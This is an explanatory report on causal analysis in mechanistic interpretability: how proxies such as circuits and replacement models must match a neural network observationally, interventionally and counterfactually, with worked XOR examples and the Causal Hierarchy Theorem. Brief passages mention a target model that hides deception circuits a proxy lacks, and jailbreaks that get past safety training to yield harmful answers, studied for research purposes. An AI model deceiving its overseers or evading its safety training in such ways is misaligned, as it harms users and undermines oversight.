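# Observational, interventional and counterfactual agreement between a neural network and its proxy

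## Networks, proxies and causal models

A neural network is a function built from a long chain of simple numerical steps: multiplications by stored numbers (the weights), additions, and a few fixed nonlinear operations. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples, and the finished network may play Go or predict how a protein folds by a method its makers never specified. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this method from the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output.

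Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field's starting point as a reversal of the usual order of science. A researcher studying a network starts with its complete formal specification. She can compute the output for any input, read any activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any intermediate value, but she usually still cannot say why the network does what it does. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, say that in an obvious sense we know every low-level causal fact about a network, but that these facts don't give us any principle we could act on. For example, a list of the several billion multiplications that produce an output is a true explanation of that output, but nobody can use it.

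To explain a neural network, researchers build a simpler system and study that. The network is called the *model* or the *target*, and the simpler system that describes or predicts it is the *proxy*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, treats all explanations of networks as a kind of compression, in which the researcher looks for a smaller object that gives the right answers to the questions she cares about. On that view, even a single accuracy figure counts as a very small proxy. Most of the interesting proxies have more internal structure, and they fall into roughly four kinds.

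### Four kinds of proxy

**Circuits.** A circuit is a subgraph of the network's own computational graph, in which nodes are components and arrows show the flow of information. A researcher proposes it as the part responsible for some behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the name of the person who receives a gift. To run the circuit alone, the researcher ablates everything outside it, which means replacing the activations there with zero, an average or a value from another input. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

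**Replacement models.** The nodes of a circuit are often hard to interpret because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A replacement model swaps parts of the network for learned parts whose units are easier to interpret. The usual tools are sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few "features" in a large dictionary. A cross-layer transcoder uses such features to reproduce the output of the network's MLP blocks, which transform information at one position in the text at a time. For a given prompt, the researcher can then draw a graph of which features influenced which. In the tracing method that Barez and colleagues describe, the transcoder only approximates the MLP blocks, and the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between positions, stay fixed at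 their values for that prompt. The graph therefore does not show how the network arrived at those patterns.

A **high-level causal model** is an algorithm that a person writes down before testing whether the network carries it out. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it follows this algorithm, with four neurons in the first hidden layer representing the first check and the other four representing the second. For a network trained on the same task, they note that looking at the weights gives no insight into whether it uses the algorithm. A proxy of this kind needs an alignment map, a rule that matches the network's states and interventions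 to those of the algorithm, and much of the difficulty is in finding a credible one.

**Imitators.** The last kind is a separate model, usually smaller, trained to reproduce the network's outputs. Engineers call this distillation and mostly use it to save computing costs, but an imitator with a readable form, such as a short decision tree, can also serve as an explanation. Of the four kinds, an imitator has the weakest tie to the network. A circuit and a pruned network (one with the less useful units deleted) both keep some of the original components. An imitator that starts from random weights is tied to the network only through the outputs it learned from, so there is no ready-made correspondence between its parts and the network's.

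These kinds overlap somewhat. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, groups hand-written causal models, pruned networks, compressed networks and circuits together because each is a simpler causal object that is claimed to preserve the relevant causal behaviour of the original. All of them face what Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so a proxy may contain features and circuits that the original lacks, or lack some that the original has. In their safety-testing example, researchers search a proxy for circuits that produce deception and find none, but the target, which is the system people will actually use, may still contain them.

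### Structural causal models

To say precisely what it would take for a proxy to match its target, one needs a common description of both. The standard choice is the structural causal model, or SCM, which has four parts:

- *exogenous variables* U, whose values come from outside the system;
- *endogenous variables* V₁, …, V_d, whose values the system computes;
- a function for each endogenous variable, V_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i (the "parents" of V_i) are the endogenous variables that the function reads and U_i are the exogenous variables it reads, if any;
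- a probability distribution P_U over the exogenous variables.

Drawing an arrow from each parent to each of its children gives the causal graph. If the graph has no loops, the exogenous values determine all the others, which one can compute by drawing U from P_U and applying the functions in order, from parents to children. An SCM also supports interventions, so its functions must describe more than which values tend to occur together. The intervention do(V_i = v) replaces the function f_i with the constant v and leaves every other function unchanged. Variables downstream of V_i then respond to v as they would to any other value of V_i, while variables upstream are unaffected.

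A network fits this mould with almost no work. Asiaee's running case is a plain feedforward network with two hidden layers. Writing X for the input, L₁ and L₂ for the activations of the two layers and Y for the output, the network computes

L₁ = f₁(X), L₂ = f₂(L₁), Y = f₃(L₂).

In the causal model of a network, the input X is the exogenous variable, the activations and the output are endogenous variables, the layers' operations are the functions, and the computation graph is the causal graph. The network is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed. If the system also draws random numbers, as a chatbot does when it samples its next word, those draws are exogenous variables too. Setting one neuron to zero is an intervention on one coordinate of L₂. Copying an activation from one run into another, a common technique, is also an intervention.

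The researcher has to supply the remaining part, the distribution over inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies this distribution with the behaviour under study, such as arithmetic prompts for studying how a language model adds, or factual questions on some topic for studying how it recalls facts. The same weights with a different input distribution therefore give a different SCM. Geiger and colleagues leave out probability because the network is deterministic, and treat the inputs as variables without parents whose values the experimenter sets. That is enough for asking whether two systems ever disagree. Measuring how often they disagree, as nearly every published score does, requires a distribution.

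The researcher also chooses how finely to divide the network. The variables might be single neurons, whole layers or attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention module). In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each attention module and MLP block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components read from that total. Nearly every component is therefore a possible cause of every component after it, which makes the full causal graph far too dense to inspect by eye. A researcher who proposes a circuit is hypothesising that most of the graph's arrows can be left out when explaining one behaviour.

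In one respect, interpretability is easier than economics or medicine, where the causal graph is itself in doubt and many experiments are impossible. The target network's SCM is known exactly, and anyone with the weights can intervene on it. The relation between that SCM and the proxy's is still uncertain.

### A network with two hidden units

A very small case is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let the inputs A and B be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. The network has two hidden units and one output:

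H1 = A AND B, H2 = A OR B, Y = H2 AND NOT H1.

| A | B | H1 | H2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This is a small neural network in which each unit outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. H1 outputs 1 when A + B is at least 2, H2 when A + B is at least 1, and Y when H2 − H1 is at least 1. The hidden units are needed because a single threshold unit can only divide the square of possible inputs along one straight line, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1).

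As an SCM, the network has exogenous variables A and B, with probability 1/4 on each of the four input pairs, and endogenous variables H1, H2 and Y. Arrows run from both inputs to both hidden units, and from both hidden units to the output. The combination H1 = 1, H2 = 0 appears in no row of the table, because H1 is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and H2 is then 1 as well. An experimenter can still force the network into that state.

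### Same outputs and same steps

Now consider a proxy with two different hidden units, G1 = A AND NOT B and G2 = B AND NOT A, and with output G1 OR G2. It also computes XOR, so it agrees with the network on all four inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that it has *behavioural faithfulness*, because it gives the same outputs as the network. They would also say that it lacks explanatory faithfulness, which this report calls *mechanistic faithfulness*, because it doesn't reach those outputs by the same causal steps. Someone who studied the proxy would wrongly conclude that the network has a unit that fires only when A is 1 and B is 0. The term "faithfulness" can mislead readers of the literature, since a circuit's "faithfulness" score often measures only how closely its outputs match those of the full network.

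A proxy built from the network's own parts can match the network's outputs and still omit a unit that can drive them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal units each copy the single input bit and the output is the OR of the two copies. Setting either copy to zero leaves the output correct for both possible inputs. Circuits with only the first copy, only the second or both therefore match the network's outputs equally well, although only the circuit with both includes everything that can drive the output. Telling them apart requires forcing one copy to 1 while the input is 0.

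It is hard to say exactly what "the same steps" requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition requires the intermediate values given by the explanation to closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, on inputs from some data distribution. Taken literally, this would allow a proxy that stores the rows of the XOR table and retrieves H1, H2 and Y directly from A and B. Every intermediate value would be correct, but the proxy's hidden units would have no effect on its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi presumably intend something stronger, since they also require explanations in this field to be causal. Asiaee includes the stronger requirement in the claim of fidelity itself, so the simpler object should match the original under corresponding manipulations of their internal variables as well as on ordinary inputs.

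The disagreement is about which questions a proxy has to answer correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a compact way to write this down. Let q be a causal question about the target C, let q(C) be the true answer and S_e(q) the answer that proxy e gives, and let D measure the error. The score of the proxy is the expected error

L_μ(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D( q(C), S_e(q) ) ],

where μ is a distribution over questions. A proxy can have a perfect score under one μ and a terrible one under another, and the position paper leaves the choice of μ to the researcher's purpose, provided that she declares it.

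Causal questions come in three levels. Observational questions concern what happens on ordinary inputs. Interventional questions concern what happens when somebody forces a part to a given value. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case if a part had been different, given what did happen in that case. The lookup table matches the network at the first level but not at the second. The rest of the subject depends on whether a proxy must match its target at all three levels to count as mechanistically faithful, or only at some of them.

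## The three kinds of query

An SCM with known functions and a known distribution over its exogenous variables determines the answer to every causal question about it, but different kinds of question take different work to answer. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who sorted these questions into three levels, calls the classification the ladder of causation and matches its levels to seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the levels formally and calls them "layers". *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses the same term and warns readers not to confuse these layers with those of a neural network.

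### Definitions

A setting u gives a value to every exogenous variable. For a network that draws no random numbers, u is one input. Running the SCM on u gives every endogenous variable a value, and Y(u) is the value of Y. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x. Y_x(u) is the value of Y when the altered SCM is run on the same u, which Bareinboim and colleagues call the potential response.

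An observational query (level 1) involves only the unaltered system. The probability that Y equals y is the total probability of the settings that produce it:

P(y) = Σ P(u), over all u with Y(u) = y.

The conditional probability P(y | x) is P(x, y) / P(x). In effect, one keeps only the runs in which X equals x and finds how often Y equals y among them.

An interventional query (level 2) concerns the system as altered by do(X = x):

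P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(u), over all u with Y_x(u) = y.

An interventional query counts every setting at its original weight, including those in which X would have taken some other value, and the intervention overwrites X in them. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate how this differs from an observational query with a game in which an observer learns only the sum and the difference of two dice. If the sum really is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. If somebody reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 with probability 1/6, as before, because the sum has no effect on the difference.

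A counterfactual query (level 3) concerns several versions of the system at once:

P(Y_x = y, …, Z_w = z) = Σ P(u), over all u with Y_x(u) = y, …, and Z_w(u) = z.

A counterfactual query concerns how often several versions of the same system produce a given combination of results. One version might have X forced to x, another might have W forced to w, and a third might be the system as it actually ran. The versions have to share the same noise u, because otherwise the query would only compare separate experiments on separate samples. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) includes this condition by defining a counterfactual as the value of the whole system under an intervention, computed with the same realisation of the noise.

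The lower levels are special cases of this formula. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) defines level 2 as the part of level 3 where every term has the same intervention, so all terms describe the same altered world. Level 1 is the part where no term has an intervention, so all terms describe the actual world. The usual counterfactual question, P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Y = y′), combines one altered world with the actual one. It is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

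### Three answers from one network

This example uses the XOR network again, with H1 = A AND B, H2 = A OR B and Y = H2 AND NOT H1. The last two columns of the table are new and show the output for each input when H1 is forced to 0 or to 1. Each row has probability 1/4.

| A | B | H1 | H2 | Y | Y with H1 forced to 0 | Y with H1 forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
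| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The observational query P(Y = 1 | H1 = 0) uses only the three rows in which H1 is 0. The output is 1 in two of them, so the answer is 2/3.

The interventional query P(Y = 1 | do(H1 = 0)) uses all four rows and the column in which H1 is forced to 0. That column contains three 1s, so the answer is **3/4**. Unlike the observational query, this one includes the input (1,1), which also produces a 1 when H1 is held at 0.

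The counterfactual query is for the probability that, in a run whose output was 0, the output would have been 1 had H1 been 0. Pearl's procedure for answering such queries has three steps.

1. *Abduction* uses the evidence to update the distribution over the exogenous variables. Only (0,0) and (1,1) give Y = 0. They were equally likely to begin with, so each now has probability 1/2, and the other two inputs have probability 0.
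2. *Action* makes the change that the question supposes. The constant 0 replaces H1 = A AND B, while the functions for H2 and Y stay as they were.
3. *Prediction* runs the altered network on the updated distribution. On (0,0), H2 is 0 and the output is still 0. On (1,1), H2 is 1, H1 is now 0, and the output is 1. The answer is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = **1/2**.

The three queries differ in which of these steps they use. The observational query updates on evidence (H1 = 0) and then runs the network unaltered. The interventional query alters the network but has no evidence to update on. The counterfactual query does both, and its evidence comes from the run before the alteration.

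Whenever H1 is 0, the output equals H2, so all three answers are probabilities that H2 is 1. They differ because each query gives different evidence about the inputs. Forcing H1 to 0 gives no evidence about A and B, because the experimenter sets H1 regardless of their values, so the probability is 3/4. Observing H1 = 0 rules out (1,1), one of the inputs that turn H2 on, and lowers the probability to 2/3. Observing Y = 0 instead rules out both mixed inputs and lowers it to 1/2.

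Some interventional queries have no observational counterpart. For example, no input produces H1 = 1 with H2 = 0, so the probability of Y given that combination is undefined. Under do(H1 = 1, H2 = 0), however, the output is 0.

The do-notation cannot express the counterfactual question. In *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's classification, P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y given that we set X to x and "subsequently observe" Z = z, so whatever follows the do-expression is evidence from the altered run. P(Y = 1 | do(H1 = 0), Y = 0) is therefore the probability that the output is 1 in an altered run whose output is 0, which is trivially 0. The counterfactual question is how likely the output is to be 1 in the altered run, given that it was 0 in the actual run. Expressing this requires two symbols for the output, Y and Y_{H1=0}, and hence a joint distribution over both.

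*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) places a quantity at level 2 if it depends only on the separate (marginal) distribution of each potential outcome. Level 3 covers quantities that depend on the joint distribution of outcomes in different worlds, or that concern a single individual. In the XOR network, the output is 1 in half of ordinary runs and in three quarters of runs with H1 forced to 0. These marginal figures alone would allow the counterfactual answer to be anything from 1/2 to 1. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that almost every SCM leaves some gap of this kind between the levels.

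The boundary between levels 2 and 3 depends partly on convention. Suppose we ask how often the output would have been 1 had H1 been 0, among runs in which H1 was actually 1. Only (1,1) qualifies, so the answer is 1. Xia and Bareinboim's definition makes this a level-3 query because it combines the actual H1 with an altered Y. Wu and Wang would put it at level 2. They argue that its counterpart in medicine, the effect of a treatment on the people who received it, requires only the separate outcome distributions within that group. Our question about runs with Y = 0 belongs to level 3 under either convention because it conditions on the outcome itself. We use Xia and Bareinboim's definitions here.

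The answer to a counterfactual query also depends on how much we know about the actual run. Given only Y = 0, the answer is 1/2. Given H1 = 1 as well, abduction leaves a single input, (1,1), and the answer rises to 1. Bareinboim and colleagues call this kind of quantity the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a supposed cause, given that both did occur. H1 = 1 was necessary for the output of 0 on input (1,1), whereas on input (0,0) the output would have been 0 whatever the value of H1.

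### When the answers point in opposite directions

In the XOR network, the three answers are fairly close together. Bareinboim and colleagues also give a medical example in which the answers support opposite advice. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease, and only they develop a certain symptom. Physicians tend to give a drug to patients with that symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. About 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If an official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive; if she withheld it from everyone, 40% would. The observational figures make the drug look good because resistance makes patients more likely both to receive it and to survive, much as A and B jointly drive H1 and H2.

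Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken the drug. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 11% would still have survived with it. So the drug is harmful as a general policy, but the physicians were mostly right to withhold it. Neither the survival rates nor the effect of a uniform policy is enough to establish that the physicians were mostly right.

No experiment could check the 2% figure directly, because the patients are dead. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, point out more generally that a counterfactual can be defined mathematically even when no experiment can measure it. They also study systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of an input on the same unit. Counterfactuals are easier to check in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun it on the same input with any part changed.

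### Evidence about refusal

The same distinctions apply to language models. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request, to explain what evidence at each level does and does not support.

At level 1, a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused or complied, and tests whether the activations h at some layer predict the label y, that is, whether P(y | h) differs from P(y). She usually uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. If the probe succeeds, she can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. The information could be a by-product that later components never use, or an earlier component could cause both the activations and the refusal.

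At level 2, she overwrites the activations with a chosen value h̃ and compares P(y | do(h = h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference supports the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions she tested. It doesn't show that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other components might produce the same effect. It also doesn't show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

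A level 3 query starts from a particular failure, in which a jailbreak x₀ produced activations h₀ and a harmful answer y₀. The researcher asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. If she finds one, she can claim that it would have caused a refusal on this forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), but she needs a structural model that covers other prompts to extend the claim to them.

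The level-3 finding concerns one prompt, while the level-2 finding is an average over many, so a higher level does not mean a more general conclusion. Joshi and colleagues' rule that evidence at one level does not support claims at the next is about the kind of question the evidence can be used to answer. Their level-3 question is also rather easy to answer if the researcher can change any part of the network. Replacing an entire layer's activations with those from a prompt that the model refused will generally produce a refusal, but this explains little about why the jailbreak worked. Limiting the change to a small, specified part of the network would be more informative.

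Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as asserting something at a higher level than the evidence supported. This estimate is rough because language models did the annotation with human oversight, the sample was not stratified, and the group inferred each claim's level from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely. The group attributes the mismatch to the field's unsettled terminology and does not treat the figure as a sign that the findings are unreliable.

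### Other uses of "counterfactual"

Researchers often call an input counterfactual when it is a minimally edited copy of another input, such as a prompt with one name changed. Joshi and colleagues class such edits as level-2 interventions on the input. In an SCM whose exogenous variable u is the input, an edit changes u, which a level-3 query holds fixed. One can still ask the level-3 question of whether a particular run would have gone differently with an edited prompt, but then any random draws have to stay the same.

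Editing the input is also an imprecise way to study a network's internal parts. If we change the XOR network's input from (0,0) to (0,1), the output goes from 0 to 1, but H1 stays at 0 and the change comes through H2. If we had treated the edit as a test of H1, we would have credited the wrong unit.

A company or public body might give a *counterfactual explanation* to a person affected by a decision. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been £5,000 higher. To produce this, someone searches for a small change to the application that reverses the network's decision. The explanation describes how the network would respond to the changed application. It may be wrong about what would have happened if she had really earned more, because her savings and debts would probably have been different too. Working out that result would require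 a causal model of her finances.

Editing inputs cannot distinguish two systems that compute the same function of those inputs, and neither can an explanation of this sort. The XOR proxy with different hidden units, for example, gives the same answer as the network after every possible input edit, and a loan applicant would receive the same explanation whichever system the lender used. Any number of input edits therefore tests only behavioural faithfulness.

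A *patched forward pass* changes activations inside the network, and it is the hardest of these cases to classify. Joshi and colleagues imagine a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher replaces the activation at layer 5 with the one from "The Colosseum is in" and runs the rest of the computation. Joshi and colleagues argue that even if the output becomes "Rome", this does not justify saying that the model would have answered "Rome" had layer 5 been different, because the researcher has carried out only the action step. She would also have to infer what else determined the original run (abduction) and hold it fixed (prediction), and patching by itself supplies no structural model for either step. They conclude that most such statements are level-2 claims "narrated counterfactually".

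That seems too strict for the XOR network, whose only exogenous variables are its two input bits. Anyone patching the network already knows both bits, so there is nothing left to infer. If we copy H1 = 0 from a run on (0,0) into a run on (1,1), the output becomes 1, which is the correct counterfactual answer for that input. The level of the query here depends on how we use the patched outputs. If we average them over all four inputs, we get the interventional answer, 3/4. If we average them only over the inputs whose original output was 0, we get the counterfactual answer, 1/2.

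Joshi and colleagues' objection is clearly strong when a model samples its words at random, because a second run of the same prompt may then end differently even without a patch. To learn what the patch would have changed on the original run, the researcher has to reuse that run's random draws. This leaves open how far levels 2 and 3 still differ when a network is deterministic.

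## Why agreement at one level does not secure the next

A proxy that agrees with the network on every ordinary input can still be wrong about interventions, and one that agrees under interventions can still be wrong about counterfactuals. A researcher might want to infer agreement under interventions from agreement on ordinary inputs, because interventions are harder to test exhaustively. Two small examples prove that neither inference is valid in general.

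Xia and colleagues define agreement in terms of whole levels. Let L_i(M) be the collection of all level-i distributions that an SCM M produces over its endogenous variables. Two SCMs M₁ and M₂ with the same endogenous variables are *level-i consistent* if

L_i(M₁) = L_i(M₂).

Level-1 consistency requires the network and its proxy to have the same joint distribution over all the endogenous variables, including hidden units. Level-2 consistency requires this under every intervention, including those that force several variables at once. Level-3 consistency requires the same joint distribution over every combination of actual and altered worlds. Most proxies have fewer or coarser variables than their targets. Xia and Bareinboim extend the definition to that case, but the examples below use the same variables for both.

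Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, in their textbook on causal inference, and Bongers and colleagues use the terms observational, interventional and counterfactual *equivalence* for much the same three relations. But *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) cites a textbook criterion for counterfactual equivalence that allows the functions to differ but requires full recovery of the exogenous distribution, which level-3 consistency does not require. For example, suppose one SCM has the single function Y = U, where U is 1 with probability 0.3, and another has Y = 1 − U, where U is 1 with probability 0.7. Their functions and exogenous distributions differ, but every question about Y has the same answer in both.

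Agreement does carry downwards. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, describe each lower level as a projection of the one above. Summing a level-3 distribution over the results in all worlds but one leaves the interventional distribution for that world:

P(Y_x = y) = Σ_z P(Y_x = y, Z_w = z).

The observational distribution is the case with no intervention, so two SCMs that are consistent at level 3 must also be consistent at levels 2 and 1. This holds only if they agree on every level-3 distribution. For example, a proxy for the XOR network that always outputs 0 correctly predicts what the output would have been on input (0,0) had H1 been 1, but it is wrong on half of the ordinary inputs.

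### Same observations, different interventions

The XOR network has the output rule Y = H2 AND NOT H1. An alternative model has the same inputs and hidden units but uses the rule Y = H1 XOR H2. The table shows both outputs for all four states of the hidden units.

| H1 | H2 | Probability on ordinary inputs | Y in the network | Y in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
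| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rules differ only when H1 = 1 and H2 = 0, which no input produces. The two systems therefore have the same joint distribution over H1, H2 and Y, so they are level-1 consistent. If we force H1 to 1, the network always outputs 0, but the rival outputs 1 whenever H2 is 0, which happens on input (0,0). So P(Y = 1 | do(H1 = 1)) is 0 in the network and 1/4 in the rival.

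Forcing H2 to 0 also makes the network and the rival disagree on input (1,1), where H1 is 1. Forcing H1 to 0 or H2 to 1 does not, because neither can produce the missing combination of H1 = 1 and H2 = 0. A researcher who ablated H1 only by setting it to 0 would find perfect agreement and might wrongly conclude that the rival was level-2 consistent with the network.

This example depends on a combination of values that never occurs on ordinary inputs, but in a pair of SCMs from Bareinboim and colleagues, every combination of values of the observed variables occurs. Both SCMs have two independent fair bits, U₁ and U₂. In the first, X = U₁ and Y = U₂, so X has no effect on Y. In the second, X is 1 when U₁ = U₂ and 0 otherwise, and Y equals U₁ unless X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, in which case Y is 1. In both SCMs, all four pairs of values for X and Y have probability 1/4. Forcing X to 1 leaves the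 probability of Y = 1 at 1/2 in the first SCM but raises it to 3/4 in the second.

In the second SCM, the effect of X on Y does not show up in observational data because X and Y share the same exogenous causes. If X were an activation and Y an output, a probe would find no relation between them, although forcing X to 1 would change the output in a quarter of runs. Probing alone therefore cannot prove that a component affects the output or that it does not.

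### Same interventions, different counterfactuals

Let X and U be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1. A researcher can observe and force X and Y but not U. In one system Y = U, and in the other Y = X XOR U. Emadi builds larger examples from this pair.

| X | U | Y = U | the same, with X flipped | Y = X XOR U | the same, with X flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
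| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both systems, each of the four pairs of values for X and Y has probability 1/4, so they agree at level 1. Forcing X to either value leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, and forcing Y does the same for X, so they also agree at level 2. Now take a run with X = 0 and Y = 1. Abduction gives U = 1 in both systems. Had X been 1, Y would still have been 1 in the first system but would have been 0 in the second. In every run, had X been different, Y would have stayed the same in the first system and changed in the second.

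If X is a medical treatment and Y is recovery, a randomised trial of either system would find that half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover. The treatment has no effect on any patient in the first system, but in the second it determines every patient's outcome, helping half of them and harming the other half.

The same cancellation can mislead a researcher studying a network. Ablating X in the second system leaves the average output unchanged, so if she looks only at averages, she might leave X out of her circuit, even though flipping X changes the output on every run. She would notice the effect if she compared each run with a run on the same U with X changed.

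The two systems are the ends of a continuum. Ibeling and Icard construct a family of SCMs in which Y responds to X with probability 2ε, in either direction equally often, and is unaffected by X otherwise. Every ε between 0 and 1/2 gives the same answers at levels 1 and 2. Yet changing X would have changed Y in 20% of runs when ε = 0.1 and in 80% when ε = 0.4. The interventional answers here are compatible with any percentage from 0 to 100, although in other cases they can sometimes confine a counterfactual answer to a narrow range.

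### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are the normal case. In their terms, level j *collapses* to a lower level i relative to an SCM M* if the level-i facts about M* settle all the level-j facts, meaning that every SCM that has the same endogenous variables and is level-i consistent with M* is also level-j consistent with it. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem concerns SCMs without loops that have finitely many endogenous variables, each taking finitely many values. By the theorem, in a suitable space where each point represents all the SCMs that are level-3 consistent with one another, the points where any level collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero.

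Each point in this space is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that fixes all the level-3 answers. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions, so a set of measure zero takes up no volume. For example, the diagonal of a square has zero area, so a point picked at random from the square has probability 0 of landing on it, even though the diagonal contains infinitely many points. Similarly, an SCM drawn from any smooth distribution over the space has probability 0 of allowing a collapse, although SCMs that allow one exist.

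In the first part of their two-part proof, Bareinboim and colleagues show that every SCM has a rival that agrees with it at level 1 but disagrees at level 2. If the variables depend on each other in any way, the rival is an SCM in which every variable takes its value directly from one shared exogenous variable. The lookup table for the XOR network works this way, so forcing H1 to 0 in it leaves P(Y = 1) at 1/2 instead of the correct 3/4.

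The construction for levels 2 and 3 takes two settings of the exogenous variables that lead to different results under some intervention and swaps their results with a small probability. The distribution under each intervention stays the same, but the joint distribution across interventions changes. Ibeling and Icard's family with the parameter ε uses the same idea.

Xia and colleagues examine whether a sufficiently powerful neural network, trained on enough data, would find the right SCM anyway. They use *neural causal models* (NCMs), which are SCMs in which each endogenous variable has its own feedforward network as its function and each exogenous variable is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An exogenous variable may feed several of these networks, which allows for hidden common causes. They prove that for any SCM there is an NCM that is level-3 consistent with it, so NCMs can represent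 all of an SCM's observational, interventional and counterfactual answers.

Their Neural Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that agreement at one level does not generally guarantee agreement at a higher one. Level j of the NCMs collapses to a lower level i relative to an SCM M* if every NCM that is level-i consistent with M* is also level-j consistent with it. Under the same measure as before, the SCMs for which this happens have measure zero. Some NCM gives the right answers about interventions, but others fit the observational data equally well and give wrong ones, so the data cannot show which NCM is right. A larger proxy or longer training on the same kind of data cannot remove this problem.

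Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to yield arbitrary counterfactuals from observations and experiments is verifiable, even by someone who can run every possible experiment. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of statistical tests accepts it with near certainty in the long run when it is true, while keeping the chance of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. The result holds even when the order in which the variables take their values is known, as it is for the layers of a neural network.

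The theorem still allows inference from one level to the next with the help of assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues devote much of their work to finding assumptions that suffice. Some higher-level queries may also be answerable from the lower level, because a collapse fails if two SCMs that agree at the lower level disagree on even one higher-level query, however slightly.

We can also infer little about a particular network from a result that holds for "almost every SCM", because nobody draws networks from a smooth distribution over SCMs. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example X = U, Y = X, with U a fair coin. Intervening on X shows that Y always copies it, so any SCM that agrees on interventions must also agree on counterfactuals, and level 3 collapses to level 2. Ibeling and Icard note that the same happens in any fully deterministic SCM, where even the exogenous variables never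 vary.

A neural network with fixed weights is not fully deterministic in this sense, because its inputs vary. The pair of coins shows that varying inputs are enough for two systems to agree at level 2 but differ at level 3, since both rules fully determine Y from X and U. Interventions can reveal the difference if the researcher records U and holds it fixed while she changes X. With U held at 0, changing X from 0 to 1 leaves Y at 0 in the first system but changes it to 1 in the second. Someone with full access to a network's inputs and random draws can make this kind of comparison.

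The theorem therefore does not limit what a researcher can learn about a network whose weights she has, but it does mean she has to run the interventional tests, because a perfect score on ordinary inputs cannot replace them.

### What a known causal graph adds

The most common extra assumption is a causal graph. In this literature the graph also has a dashed two-headed arrow between any two variables that share an exogenous cause. Xia and colleagues build the graph into the proxy by letting each network in the NCM read only the variables the graph allows. They prove that, for any SCM with that graph, some NCM built this way still answers every interventional (level 2) query correctly.

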